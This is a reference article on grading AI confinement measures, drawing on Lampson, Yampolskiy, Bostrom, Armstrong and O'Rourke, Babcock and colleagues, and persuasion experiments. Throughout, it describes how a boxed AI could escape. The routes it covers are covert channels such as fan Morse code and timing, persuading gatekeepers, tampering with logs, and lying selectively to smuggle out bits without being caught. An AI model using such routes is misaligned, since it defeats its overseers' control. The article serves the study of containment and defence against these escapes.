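# Graded classifications of AI confinement measures

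## What confining an AI means and how protection is graded

AI confinement means running an AI system so that it exchanges information with the outside world, and acts on it, only in ways its operators have authorised. Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), who proposed guidelines for building confinement environments, treat "boxing" and "containment" as synonyms for the term. The environment can be a sandbox (software that limits which files, devices and networks a program can reach), a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one), or a computer behind an air gap, with no physical link to any outside network. Several authors have sorted measures like these into grades, but not all by the same criterion, and some classifications that look like scales are unranked lists.

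### The confinement problem

The confinement problem predates concerns about AI. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a computer user could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the data went no further. The problem involves three parties: a customer who supplies the data, a service (the program), and the owner of the service. Suppose the service prepares tax returns. The customer has to give it her income, and the owner has to receive a bill, but the owner should not learn her income.

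Designers of the time already knew fairly well how to stop a program from reading files without permission, but a service could still do its job badly or leak the customer's data. A wrong tax return gives the customer evidence for a complaint, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign. Lampson therefore required a confinement scheme to work on any program, even one written to defeat it. He accepted that some honest programs would stop working under such a scheme.

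He sorted the ways out into three categories, and the tax service could use any of them:

- A storage channel is anything the service can write and an outsider can read, at once or later. The service saves the income in a temporary file, and the owner keeps checking for the file until he catches it.
- A legitimate channel exists to carry information out, as the bill does. The service charges £40.37, and the 37 pence stand for an income bracket.
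- A covert channel has no communicative purpose at all. The service computes hard for a second, then idles for a second, and another program on the same machine reads the pattern from the way the machine slows down and recovers.

The lines between these channels are not always clear. Many operating systems refuse to let one program write to a file while another is reading it, so the service can send data to its owner using only read access. It holds a file open to signal a one and closes it to signal a zero, and the owner detects which by trying to write to the file. Two more files keep the sender and receiver synchronized. Lampson counted this as a storage channel, while Shmatikov's university lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, list locks as covert channels, along with system load and power consumption. A covert channel can also work despite noise. If the service has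 even a faint effect on the machine's performance, a suitable code will get the message through, though perhaps very slowly.

The first rule for closing these paths works but is too impractical to use. All the rules assume that the confined program is memoryless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Otherwise it could collect data and hand it over when its owner later ran it.

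Total isolation forbids the confined program to call any other program. This is enough to confine it, but it also rules out calls to the supervisor, the part of the operating system that manages files, memory and processor time. Hardly any useful program can do without those calls. Transitivity relaxes the rule by letting the program call another program if the customer trusts that program or if it is also confined. Since nobody can confine the supervisor, the customer has to trust it, and that trust is justified only if someone has listed and blocked every channel that runs through it.

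Masking deals with the legitimate and covert channels by letting the customer determine what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from a published price list, and the owner accepts or refuses it, much as a supplier does with a purchase order. The supervisor enforces the pattern of activity the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

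Lampson added the other three rules because he found the first, total isolation, "quite impractical". A totally isolated program never calls another program, so the transitivity rule would have nothing to apply to. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2024) overlook this in *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* when they present all four rules as minimum requirements for confining an AI.

Enforcement can also take a lot of resources. A customer who will accept some leakage can use fewer by limiting the channel's capacity, the number of bits it can carry. If a bill can show only 1,024 different amounts, it carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, so twelve monthly bills carry at most 120. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) restates the general guarantee that leakage is at most the capacity per message times the number of messages.

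### From programs to AI systems

The tax service had a human accomplice outside. An AI system pursuing its own aims may not need one, and its operators often fear that it will affect the world rather than leak a secret. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers described the ideal of a "leakproof" singularity. A singularity is a hypothetical runaway process in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the plan is to start AI systems in simulated worlds, study their behaviour there without letting anything leak out, and only then let them interact with the real world.

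Chalmers himself recognized that an AI with no effect on anybody is useless, and that merely watching a simulated world lets information out of it. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from a formal definition. Its contained machine is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that meets two conditions. The machine must not reveal classified information while it computes, for instance by encoding it in binary through its left and right steps along the tape. And whenever it produces an output, that output must neither encode the information nor lead to its later release through another agent's use of the output. Complete imprisonment in a simulation makes everything about the real world classified, so a machine that meets both conditions cannot help with any real-world problem.

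Any useful box lets something through, so the practical question is what and how much. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) took up Chalmers's idea and defined it along the lines of the older confinement problem. He describes the AI confinement problem as keeping an AI in a setting where nothing crosses the boundary, through a legitimate or covert channel, without approval from whoever is in charge of the confinement. Any unapproved crossing is an escape, whether or not the AI has copied itself to another machine.

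The definition depends heavily on approval, which is hard to judge in some cases. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, a research agenda with contributions from people at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit, notes that an AI could escape without disabling any safeguards, by giving its user information that serves a larger plan for gaining influence. The operators approved of getting an answer but not of the plan it served. Similarly, when operators leave a network connection open by mistake, their settings permit traffic they did not intend to allow. Intention is the better test in both cases, because if approval meant whatever the settings permit, a badly built box could never count as having failed.

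### Kinds of measure and grades of protection

Much of the literature sorts confinement measures without ranking them. The best-known list is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which separates capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. The EA Forum's entry on capability control lists his four methods: boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. A reader's chapter notes, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote some of the definitions. Boxing puts the system in an environment where it is "unable to cause harm". Incentive methods put it in an environment that gives it strong reasons of its own to avoid harmful behaviour. Stunting reduces its internal capabilities, and tripwires automatically detect and react to actual or attempted containment failures.

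Bostrom thought that developers must have such methods in place before an AI reaches superintelligence, because afterwards it may be impossible to constrain, according to the walkthrough of his chapter that IEET published. But the four methods have no order. Stunting is not a stronger form of boxing, and a developer might add a tripwire to any of the others. *Superintelligence 13*, a post for an online reading group on the book, objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence and offer no safe way to use one to its full capacity, though it allows that this may be too pessimistic. The objection applies equally to all three methods, so it doesn't rank them either.

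The list in *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* is closer to engineering. Software containment covers virtual machines, restricted input and output, and analysis that checks in advance whether a program will use the network. Psychological containment concerns the people around the AI, and includes psychological screening, surveillance of operators, staged false alarms, and requiring two authorised humans for critical decisions. Hardware containment addresses the radio waves, vibrations and small changes in power draw that a disconnected computer might still use to signal. Tripwires, used for detection and response, have their own heading. The headings group measures by what an AI might attack and do not rank them. A laboratory would want something under each heading, and one with excellent shielding but gullible staff would not have reached a higher level of confinement.

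A grading has to rank the items in a list like this and specify the property it ranks them by.

Two boxes are easy to rank when one is a stricter version of the other. Let P(g) be the set of exchanges that grade g permits. If P(2) is a proper subset of P(1), grade 2 forbids everything that grade 1 forbids and more, so it is clearly stricter. Real boxes often can't be ordered this way. For example, one box might allow free conversation but no internet access, while another lets the AI download web pages but answer only yes or no. Neither permitted set contains the other. Anyone who ranks the two boxes has to decide how to weigh conversation against downloads, whether or not their scale explains that decision.

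Containers for AI can be graded on several criteria. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes a good container as one that prevents arbitrary effects on the world, is hard to disable by accident, lets people inspect the AI, and is something AI builders actually want to use. A container could prevent those effects very well but appeal so little to builders that nobody runs it. Ranking containers by security could therefore give a different order from ranking them by overall quality.

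According to *Guillotine* (2025), a systems paper on isolating malicious AI models, Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels for the environment in which a model runs, with stricter operational requirements at each higher level. The levels rank protection against theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. *Guillotine* notes that this is a narrower problem than sandboxing a malicious AI. A thief has to break in, whereas the AI is already inside, so a high security level does not imply strong protection against escape. Yampolskiy's levels of communication and the division into light, medium and heavy containment are also scales, but each measures something different.

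### Five failures and four kinds of assurance

Scales that measure different things can be compared only against a common standard. The two lists below are this reference's own. Their examples come from the cited sources, which do not use the lists in this form. The first list gives five ways a box can fail.

- Software breakout: the AI exploits a flaw in the program that confines it. A bug in virtualisation software, for example, could let code inside the virtual machine take over the real computer underneath.
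- Leakage through a channel: Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, imagines an AI that controls its processor's cooling fan and uses it to send Morse code. Chen and colleagues give the case of two beeps from a soundcard, with the message in the length of the pause.
- Persuasion of people: the target is a gatekeeper, someone with the power to release the AI or widen its access. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the AI offers to cure a guard's relative of an incurable disease in return for its freedom.
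- Tampering with logs or tests: *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* raises the possibility that an AI could censor its own log by mixing in control characters, which a screen obeys instead of displaying. It might equally act harmless for as long as an inspection lasts.
- A boundary wrongly set up by its operators: they spread the AI over more machines and, in doing so, connect it to the internet by accident.

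Chen and colleagues list some further escape routes. An AI might exploit physical laws that humans have not discovered, which would be leakage through a channel nobody could have listed. Terrorists or robot-rights activists might break in and free the AI without any act on its part, so preventing this is a matter of guarding the building. Information leaking in, say from a library or the internet, makes the other failures more likely, though it is not itself an escape. An AI that has read about human weaknesses and the limits of human technology can exploit both more easily.

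A measure that works against one failure may do nothing about another. For example, an air gap does not make an operator less susceptible to flattery by the AI. Of these failures, only a mistaken boundary requires no cleverness from the AI.

The second list is a true scale. It ranks kinds of assurance by how far a claim of protection extends beyond the cases already tried.

Proof under stated assumptions covers the most cases, including inputs that no tester would have thought of. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives the example of the seL4 kernel (a kernel is the core of an operating system), which its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. This gives a strong guarantee against crashes and unsafe operations. The guarantee depends on a fixed and known model of the machine and covers only what is in the specification, so a proof about a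 kernel does not cover the cooling fan or the guard.

A measured bound gives a figure for the worst-case leak, such as the ten bits per bill. Even a correct figure can mislead, because a small leak can still be harmful. Schroeder de Witt supposes that the service and its owner can both reason and share enough background knowledge to settle, without communicating, on the most damaging fact in the customer's file. The service then needs only one bit to tell its owner whether that fact is true, for example whether the customer has a particular medical diagnosis. Cutting the channel from ten bits to one would therefore prevent hardly any of the harm.

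On this argument, a limit on leakage supports a conclusion about harm only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the common ground to single out a harmful fact, or the remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact (the average number of bits needed to report it). The last condition is easy to meet when the harm is spread over a long record, but hard to meet when it depends on one fact. For a diagnosis that one customer in a hundred has, the entropy is −0.01 log₂ 0.01 − 0.99 log₂ 0.99, or about 0.08 bits, so even a one-bit channel has about twelve times too much capacity. It is natural to expect a capable AI to pick out the most harmful bit to leak, but there is no reason to expect this of an ordinary program.

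A record of tests comes next. For example, a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker, might spend a month trying to escape a sandbox and fail. Their failure shows what those testers could do with their tools, and it is weaker evidence that the sandbox will hold an AI the further the AI's abilities exceed theirs.

Expert judgement is the weakest of the four kinds. An example is Yampolskiy's opinion that long-term, secure confinement of AI is unlikely, and that a good protocol would gain researchers a little time. The stronger kinds often depend on judgement too. The masking rule blocks every channel on the customer's list, but it does not ensure that the list is complete. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would find all the channels in a system of even moderate complexity. He considered his handful of examples sufficient for the argument because they covered the full range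 he had been able to think of.

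## Grading by how much the AI may communicate

The capacity of the legitimate channel out of a box is a natural basis for grading confinement, because the operators build that channel themselves and can measure how much information it can carry. They cannot be sure of having listed every covert channel. At the loosest level the AI converses freely with its users, and at the strictest it may only answer a single question with yes or no.

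### The case for a narrow channel

The bound on the tax service's bills also applies to an AI's answers. If the operators allow m different answers to each question and ask n questions, the channel carries at most n log₂ m bits. This limit follows from counting the possible answers, so it holds whatever the AI's goals, design or intelligence. Few confinement measures are as independent of the AI's properties. A sandbox holds only if the AI fails to find a flaw in it, and training an AI to be honest helps only if the training worked.

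A short list of answers also lets the operators prepare. Before asking a yes/no question, they can write down what they will do in either case and drop the question if either plan looks dangerous. They can't do this for every possible page of text. Persuasion is also harder, because flattery, threats and arguments tailored to the listener all take words. A wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum warns that even showing humans text carries some risk, and it lists limiting the AI's inputs and outputs as one way to box it. *AI box question*, a forum post, says that a superintelligence with a text terminal could do anything to a human, but sees no risk in one that can only pick from replies such as "yes", "no", "maybe" and "the second option".

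A channel's width here is the number of bits it can carry, which can be large even when the channel looks restricted. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an earlier paper by Babcock and colleagues, advises against any two-way conversation with an AI above a certain level of intelligence and warns that narrower outputs, such as images, can still hide messages. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can carry 10,000 bits.

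### Yampolskiy's communication levels

Yampolskiy's paper on leakproofing proposed a scheme graded by communication. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, the scheme has multiple levels of communication security, and each higher level restricts both inputs and outputs more tightly. The counting argument covers only the outputs. Inputs matter because an AI with no information about its gatekeepers has less to use in persuading them.

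The scheme includes a procedure for choosing a level. Operators start at a high security level and keep the AI there for a set time. Once they have confirmed that the level is safe, they reset the AI to its initial state and move down one level. They repeat this until they reach the amount of communication they want.

Starting with strict limits makes sense because operators who begin with free conversation can't undo a leak by tightening the rules afterward. Resetting the AI between levels serves the same purpose as Lampson's assumption that a confined program is memoryless, because the AI can't carry anything it learned at one level into the next.

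The value of the waiting period is less clear. A lower level is riskier because it permits things that the level above forbids, so a month of yes/no answers without incident is poor evidence about how the AI would behave in open conversation. Resetting the AI doesn't solve this. If the AI is disposed to behave well only until it has a wide enough channel, it can work out the same plan again from the questions it receives after each reset. Most of the test results from each level therefore apply only to that level.

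### Safe questions

Yampolskiy suggests that a superintelligence limited to a one-bit channel could still be worth building if people asked it "safe questions", which he defines as questions that a human being could answer without any help from the AI. In his example, a scientist has two potential cures for cancer that seem about equally likely to work. She could develop and test either one herself in about three years. Starting with the wrong one would delay the cure by three years, so she asks the AI which to try first.

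Yampolskiy gives several reasons for calling this safe. Each answer is equally likely to be correct. A human could find the answer unaided, so the AI's help speeds up progress without changing the outcome. The answer also fits into one bit, which makes it hard to hide another message in it. A group of experts could review each proposed question to make sure it qualifies.

If exactly one of the two cures works and the scientist picks at random, she needs three years half the time and six years the other half, or 4.5 years on average. An honest and well-informed AI cuts this average by 1.5 years, to three, while a dishonest one that always names the wrong cure raises it by 1.5 years, to six.

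If she has eight candidates, trying them in random order takes 3 × 4.5 = 13.5 years on average. Three yes/no questions, each with even odds, can single out one of the eight (the first might be whether the cure is among candidates one to four). Honest answers save her 10.5 years. If dishonest answers send her to a dud first and she then tries the other seven in random order, she needs 3 + 3 × 4 = 15 years on average, again only 1.5 years more than guessing. Adding candidates increases the possible gain but not the possible loss.

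This reasoning assumes that the AI's answer affects only the order of testing. If both cures would work but have different side effects, the answer determines which one patients get first, so it changes the outcome as well as its timing.

### How secure the protocol is

Yampolskiy believed his protocol to be "verifiably secure against information leaking", even if the AI had read a full description of it. That is a good standard, because a protocol that depends on secrecy fails once the AI works out the rules. The claim is nearly right for one answer to one question. The legitimate channel carries one bit, and the operators might have made the same choice by tossing a coin, since the odds are even.

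Even if the experts correctly judge each question to be safe, a series of them may not be. Twenty yes/no answers carry 20 bits, enough to select one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages. Twenty coin flips would produce any particular sequence of answers about once in a million attempts, whereas the AI can produce it on the first attempt.

The harm 20 bits can do depends on who receives them. They can spell only about four letters, hardly enough for an argument. But if someone outside has a numbered list of a million messages or programs, 20 bits can identify any entry. A small change to the rules can also greatly increase the number of possible messages. If the AI may decline to answer yes-or-no questions, it has three options each time, so twenty replies can select one of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, messages instead of one of about a million.

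One practical objection to the protocol is that few useful questions qualify. Experts usually lean toward one answer, and a strict reviewer would have to reject any question with odds of 70 to 30. The protocol also rules out everything that humans could not discover for themselves, which is a large part of the reason for wanting a superintelligence. Some valuable questions remain, as the example of the eight candidate cures shows, but they are mainly ones where people know how to test the options and have too many to test. A request for a new cure would be much harder to put into this form.

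The other objection, that operators will gradually relax the rules, seems more serious. Suppose the AI has picked the right cure several times in a row. A question with odds of 60 to 40 now looks harmless, then one with four options, then a request for one sentence of explanation. Going from two options to four adds only one bit per answer. The operators can see the gain from each step much more easily than the risk. A run of correct answers is enough to bring this about, without any hidden message from the AI.

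Yampolskiy's levels also relax the restrictions, but on a schedule, with a period of observation and a reset each time. The schedule protects only operators who stick to it. A commenter replying to *AI box question* doubts that anyone will try, because people are eager to give current systems full web access even though nobody knows the extent of their capabilities.

"Verifiably secure" therefore refers only to how much information a correctly run protocol lets out through its answers. Yampolskiy expected the protocol as a whole only to provide more time.

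### Low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles

An oracle AI is a confined AI that may only answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that its users are still vulnerable to traps and social engineering, or may become dependent on it, but describes oracles as "strictly safer than general AIs". This must be true in terms of permitted exchanges, because a general AI may do everything an oracle may do and more. The comparison does not settle whether an oracle is safe enough.

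In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) looked for designs that would remain safe under deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that the box is perfect, so the oracle can affect the world only through its answers. They also assumed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and maximises its reward, that at least one of its possible outputs would eventually lead to its release, and that release brings the highest reward. If such an oracle can choose any output, it will choose one that frees it.

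A low-bandwidth oracle can give only answers from a list L, which its operators draw up and which should contain nothing dangerous. In the strictest case, L contains only yes and no. To allow more general answers, the operators estimate the length K of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones.

The reward then steers the oracle towards the best answer on the list. If L is a list of companies and the operators want to know whose shares will do best over the next week, the reward can be

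R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

where |L| is the number of companies and r is the rank that the chosen company achieves. With twenty companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best, 17/19 or about 0.89 for the third best, and 0 for the worst.

The design also needs the reward to be episodic, meaning that the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle with a longer horizon could give a series of answers that are individually harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose the operators trust no message longer than 5 bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might get the first half of the answer from one oracle and the second half from another. This is fine if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. If they can check only the whole answer, each oracle can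 supply half of a dangerous message, because both get the higher reward once that message frees them.

Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the best questions break down into small parts that people can verify one at a time. The search among eight cures doesn't meet this standard because checking whether the right cure is among the first four would take years of laboratory work, and the scientist wants the other two answers now.

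People read the answers of a low-bandwidth oracle, so an answer can also make itself true. For example, if the oracle names a company, investors may bid up its shares. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer would have been the same if the oracle had given no answer. The worst questions let the oracle make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it. Some questions, such as which research project to fund, have no obviously correct answer even afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the list, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turned out than the random one.

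Their other design, the counterfactual oracle, controls the incentive to manipulate and leaves the width of the channel alone. Each time the oracle answers, there is a small probability of an "erasure". If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do the operators read what it wrote. If an erasure does occur, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits to see what happens in the world, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The reward is

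R = I_E · S(F, o),

where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is a score for accuracy, and I_E equals 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. With the score S = −(F − o)², the oracle does best by stating the expected value of F. Since only erasures count, it states E(F | E), the value it expects in a world where nobody reads its answer. A message that would free the oracle earns it nothing, because after an erasure the message has no reader, and in every other case the oracle has already shut down with its zero.

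Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the predictions were erased before anyone saw them, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction, so a company due to earn 6, with a published prediction of 6, earned 7.8. During training, the network's error on the erased predictions fell to zero. Its error on the published ones did not, as the design intends, because the network was predicting what the companies would earn if nobody saw its predictions.

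The counterfactual oracle may write answers of any length, which would put it at the loose end of a scale of channel width, yet under its assumptions it has no reason to manipulate anyone. Width is therefore not a complete measure of risk. But the design gives up the main attraction of a narrow channel, which is that the limit holds however the AI works inside. If training has left an AI with a goal other than its reward, a wide channel lets it write whatever serves that goal. The low-bandwidth oracle is less exposed to this because its list of answers still excludes the dangerous message, although an AI with hostile aims would not respect the episodic condition and could spread a message over several answers.

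The counterfactual design also has practical requirements. Nobody, including the oracle, can be allowed to manipulate the automatic scoring, and nobody may read the erased answers. The operators also must not respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first oracle might expect this and would then predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The questions must have answers that the scoring system can check. For example, if the operators ask whether a treatment will work, they have to carry out the trial when the answer is erased. Otherwise, the oracle has no incentive to be right when they do read its answer.

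### Resetting the oracle after every answer

In *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, Häggström (2018) analysed a still stricter proposal by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord's oracle can only answer yes/no questions, and its operators reset it after every answer. Häggström asked whether an AI with unfriendly goals could still smuggle out a dangerous message. He concluded that this may be possible in principle, but that it is unclear whether it would work in practice, and that much depends on how well the AI can hide that its answers are dishonest.

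Concealment matters because each bit of the message replaces an honest answer. Suppose the AI sends a 20-bit message in its first 20 answers. Each bit will match the true answer about half the time, so about ten of the answers will be false. That is no better than chance, and people would soon stop consulting the oracle. If the AI uses only one answer in ten for the message, it needs 200 questions. About ten answers will still be false, but the oracle will appear to be 95% accurate.

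Checking answers helps the operators, within limits. If they verify a random fifth of the answers, they will miss each false one with probability 0.8 and all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, so they would probably catch at least one. They would then have to decide whether it was a lie or a mistake, and an oracle that is right 95% of the time will look fallible rather than hostile. A hostile AI could also give false answers only to questions that nobody can check.

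After each reset, the AI also doesn't know how much of the message it has already sent, so it has to infer which bit comes next from clues in the question, perhaps the date or subject. Operators can remove these clues. They can also limit the total number of questions, which is more dependable because they don't have to guess what counts as a clue.

### The AI-box role-plays

The arithmetic above concerns hidden messages. Whether a narrower channel also protects people from persuasion has to be tested by experiment, and for a long time the best-known evidence came from a game devised in 2002 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk. One player plays a confined AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, and they converse by text for at least two hours. The gatekeeper must keep engaging with the AI player but may refuse to release it for any reason or none. The AI player may not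 offer real-world rewards, and both players agree to keep the conversation private. By his own account, Yudkowsky played the AI five times, winning the first three games and losing the last two.

*The AGI Containment Problem* takes the game seriously, noting that Yudkowsky succeeded although the gatekeeper had money at stake and that other people have replicated the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the games informal experiments and find the success rate surprisingly high. Yampolskiy considers the protocol unscientific and thinks Yudkowsky explicitly designed it to show that confinement is impossible.

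Both views are partly right. A single win shows that a person using only text can persuade some gatekeepers to allow a release they had intended to refuse. The games can't show how often this would happen. Three wins in five are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere between about 15% and 95%, and that range assumes a random sample of gatekeepers, whereas these had volunteered. Without the transcripts, outsiders can't tell which arguments worked or whether they would work on a trained guard dealing with a real AI. Every game also allowed free conversation, so the results don't apply to an AI that can only answer yes or no.

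### Measurements of AI persuasion

There is now much better evidence on how well AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were leading models from several companies, instructed to rely on information.

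The human persuaders had good reason to do well. The laypeople in the selected group were the best of 1,154 entrants in a four-round tournament. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues by vote and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the average shift in attitude relative to the control group, and how much more the AI shifted attitudes than the human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
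|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | about 8 further hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations, but none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders exceeded the AI's average. Two other results are especially relevant to gatekeepers, who start out opposed to a release and have to judge what the AI tells them. Among people who at first opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans. The share of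 a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05).

In the second experiment's comparison most relevant to channel width, Hackenburg and colleagues limited one group of AI persuaders to human speed and message length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words and taken 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and across the groups this number closely tracked how far people changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage probably came from the volume of information it provided.

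This supports the idea that narrowing the channel weakens persuasion, but persuasion fell only modestly for such a large cut. The constrained AI wrote roughly 350 words in all (about 55 in each of 6.4 turns), against about 1,900 for the unconstrained one, and kept about 70% of the persuasive effect. An AI that can persuade as well as a coached champion debater is still a serious problem for a gatekeeper. The experiment changed length and speed together, so their effects can't be separated, and it tested nothing near the strict end of the scale, where the AI could make no factual claims at all.

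In the fourth experiment, participants talked with the AI or a canvasser from a British fundraising firm and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Relative to the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6. The effect had gone when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect among participants who returned fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This fading is little reassurance when an AI needs to persuade a gatekeeper only once.

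However, giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from releasing an AI against orders. The participants had no duty to resist and little to lose, and the two sides were strangers. A trained gatekeeper might resist better than these participants, or might do worse after months of daily contact with a helpful system, but the experiments tested neither possibility.

### Failures that a channel limit covers

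This scale provides a measured bound for only one of the five failures, leakage. The bound of n log₂ m bits is correct only if the operators count everything a recipient can observe. For example, if the AI can choose to answer after any whole number of seconds from 1 to 64, the delay can add six bits to an answer meant to carry one. Releasing every answer after a fixed delay removes those six bits. The count does not include radio signals and other covert channels across an air gap.

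The assurance against persuasion is weaker. Tests at the loose end of the scale have had discouraging results, and the strict end relies only on the judgement, which seems sound, that nobody can argue a case in one bit. Yampolskiy would also replace the people at the terminal with unintelligent programs that handle all supervision and interaction and have no option to release the AI. But the AI might still persuade the people who read and act on its answers, or those who can rewrite the programs. The programs may also have flaws that the AI can exploit, in which case the operators have replaced the risk of persuasion with a risk of software breakout.

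Limiting an AI's answers does not fix flaws in the software that confines it. It also does not prevent tampering with tests, since an AI that can only say yes or no can still answer a test question falsely. If the operators set up the boundary wrongly, the number of answers no longer measures how much the AI can communicate, because a forgotten network connection can carry more information in a second than thousands of yes/no answers.

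Even for leakage, a correct bound doesn't make the leak harmless, as the one-bit diagnosis showed. Whether it is harmless depends on K, the length of the shortest dangerous message, which Armstrong and O'Rourke leave the operators to estimate. Nobody has a method for measuring K, and K presumably shrinks as the AI gets better at choosing its words.

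## Grading by isolation mechanism and its cost

Limiting an AI's answers does little if the AI can open another way out. Blocking other ways out requires software and hardware measures, and *The AGI Containment Problem* grades these by how much they burden developers. Babcock and his co-authors thought that earlier proposals, including Yampolskiy's yes/no protocol, were too burdensome for any project with competitors. They wanted to know how much protection developers could get with less burden.

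### Light, medium and heavy containment

In the 2016 paper, a mechanism is light if it adds only a small burden, comparable to that of developing and using a software library. It is medium if it noticeably reduces the AI's performance or slows its development, and heavy if it severely hinders performance, development or usefulness. Keeping the computer's off button within reach is light because it takes almost no effort. Allowing the AI to answer only a few multiple-choice questions is heavy because developers can hardly use or study such a system.

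These definitions don't include how strong a measure is. A hundred guards who don't know what to watch for would be expensive and nearly useless, while a fixed delay before each answer might add only a minute and would still close the timing channel.

Cost and strength often rise together, so they are easy to confuse. The April 2016 version of *The AGI Containment Problem* said the existing heavy methods had theoretical guarantees against particular kinds of vulnerability. The July version weakened this to "may be amenable to" such guarantees. The later wording is safer because a method's high cost doesn't by itself prove that the method is strong.

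Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) changed the definitions in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*. They reserve "heavy" for containment that they have strong theoretical reason to think nothing can circumvent, while light and medium still depend on burden. Turchin (2021), summarising these guidelines in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, read the grades as measures of strength, so that heavy containment will work for a superintelligence and light containment works only for limited AI. He was roughly right about heavy containment, but he defined light containment by what Babcock and colleagues had only predicted, that it was unlikely to suffice for a superintelligence.

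Babcock's slides for a talk on *The AGI Containment Problem* contain a third version, based on what developers need or will put up with. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which performs at roughly human level on most cognitive tasks.)

| Grade | 2016 paper | Babcock's talk | 2017 guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Costs about as much as a software library | For developers without a working AGI, who will use it if it stays out of their way | Simple and convenient |
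| Medium | Noticeably compromises performance or ease of development | For developers willing to pay large but reasonable costs while testing | Adds modest costs, within the same order of magnitude |
| Heavy | Severely hinders performance, development or usefulness | For when only a provable guarantee will do | Strong theoretical reason to think nothing can circumvent it |

The 2017 version mixes two criteria, cost and proof. A mechanism that slows the AI a hundredfold and has no proof gets no grade, while a cheap mechanism with a proof would be both light and heavy. One of the guidelines' own examples, putting the data centre in a very inaccessible place, doesn't fit either, because it is expensive but no theory shows that an AI couldn't get around it. The 2016 definition avoids these problems because it can grade any mechanism and treats strength separately.

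One rule in the guidelines would tie the grades to strength. A medium system would use a subset of the layers in a heavy system, and a light system would use a subset of those in a medium one. Each grade would then forbid everything the grade below it forbids. This works for whole systems designed as a series, but not for single mechanisms, since a limit on answers doesn't include a sandbox.

A cost grade predicts whether anyone will use a measure. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues expected researchers who don't believe they are close to human-level AI to accept only convenient measures. Researchers who know they may be dealing with human-level AI would probably accept medium measures. Anyone who adopted heavy measures would fall behind in a race. Babcock and colleagues considered light measures enough for the research of the time, but unlikely to be enough for an AGI that had shown it could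 improve itself.

The trade-off between security and usability is one of seven subproblems in the guidelines. The others are threat modelling (working out what the AI may want and be able to do), concrete mechanisms, managing sensitive information, human factors, tripwires, and graceful degradation (a single flaw should not make the whole system fail).

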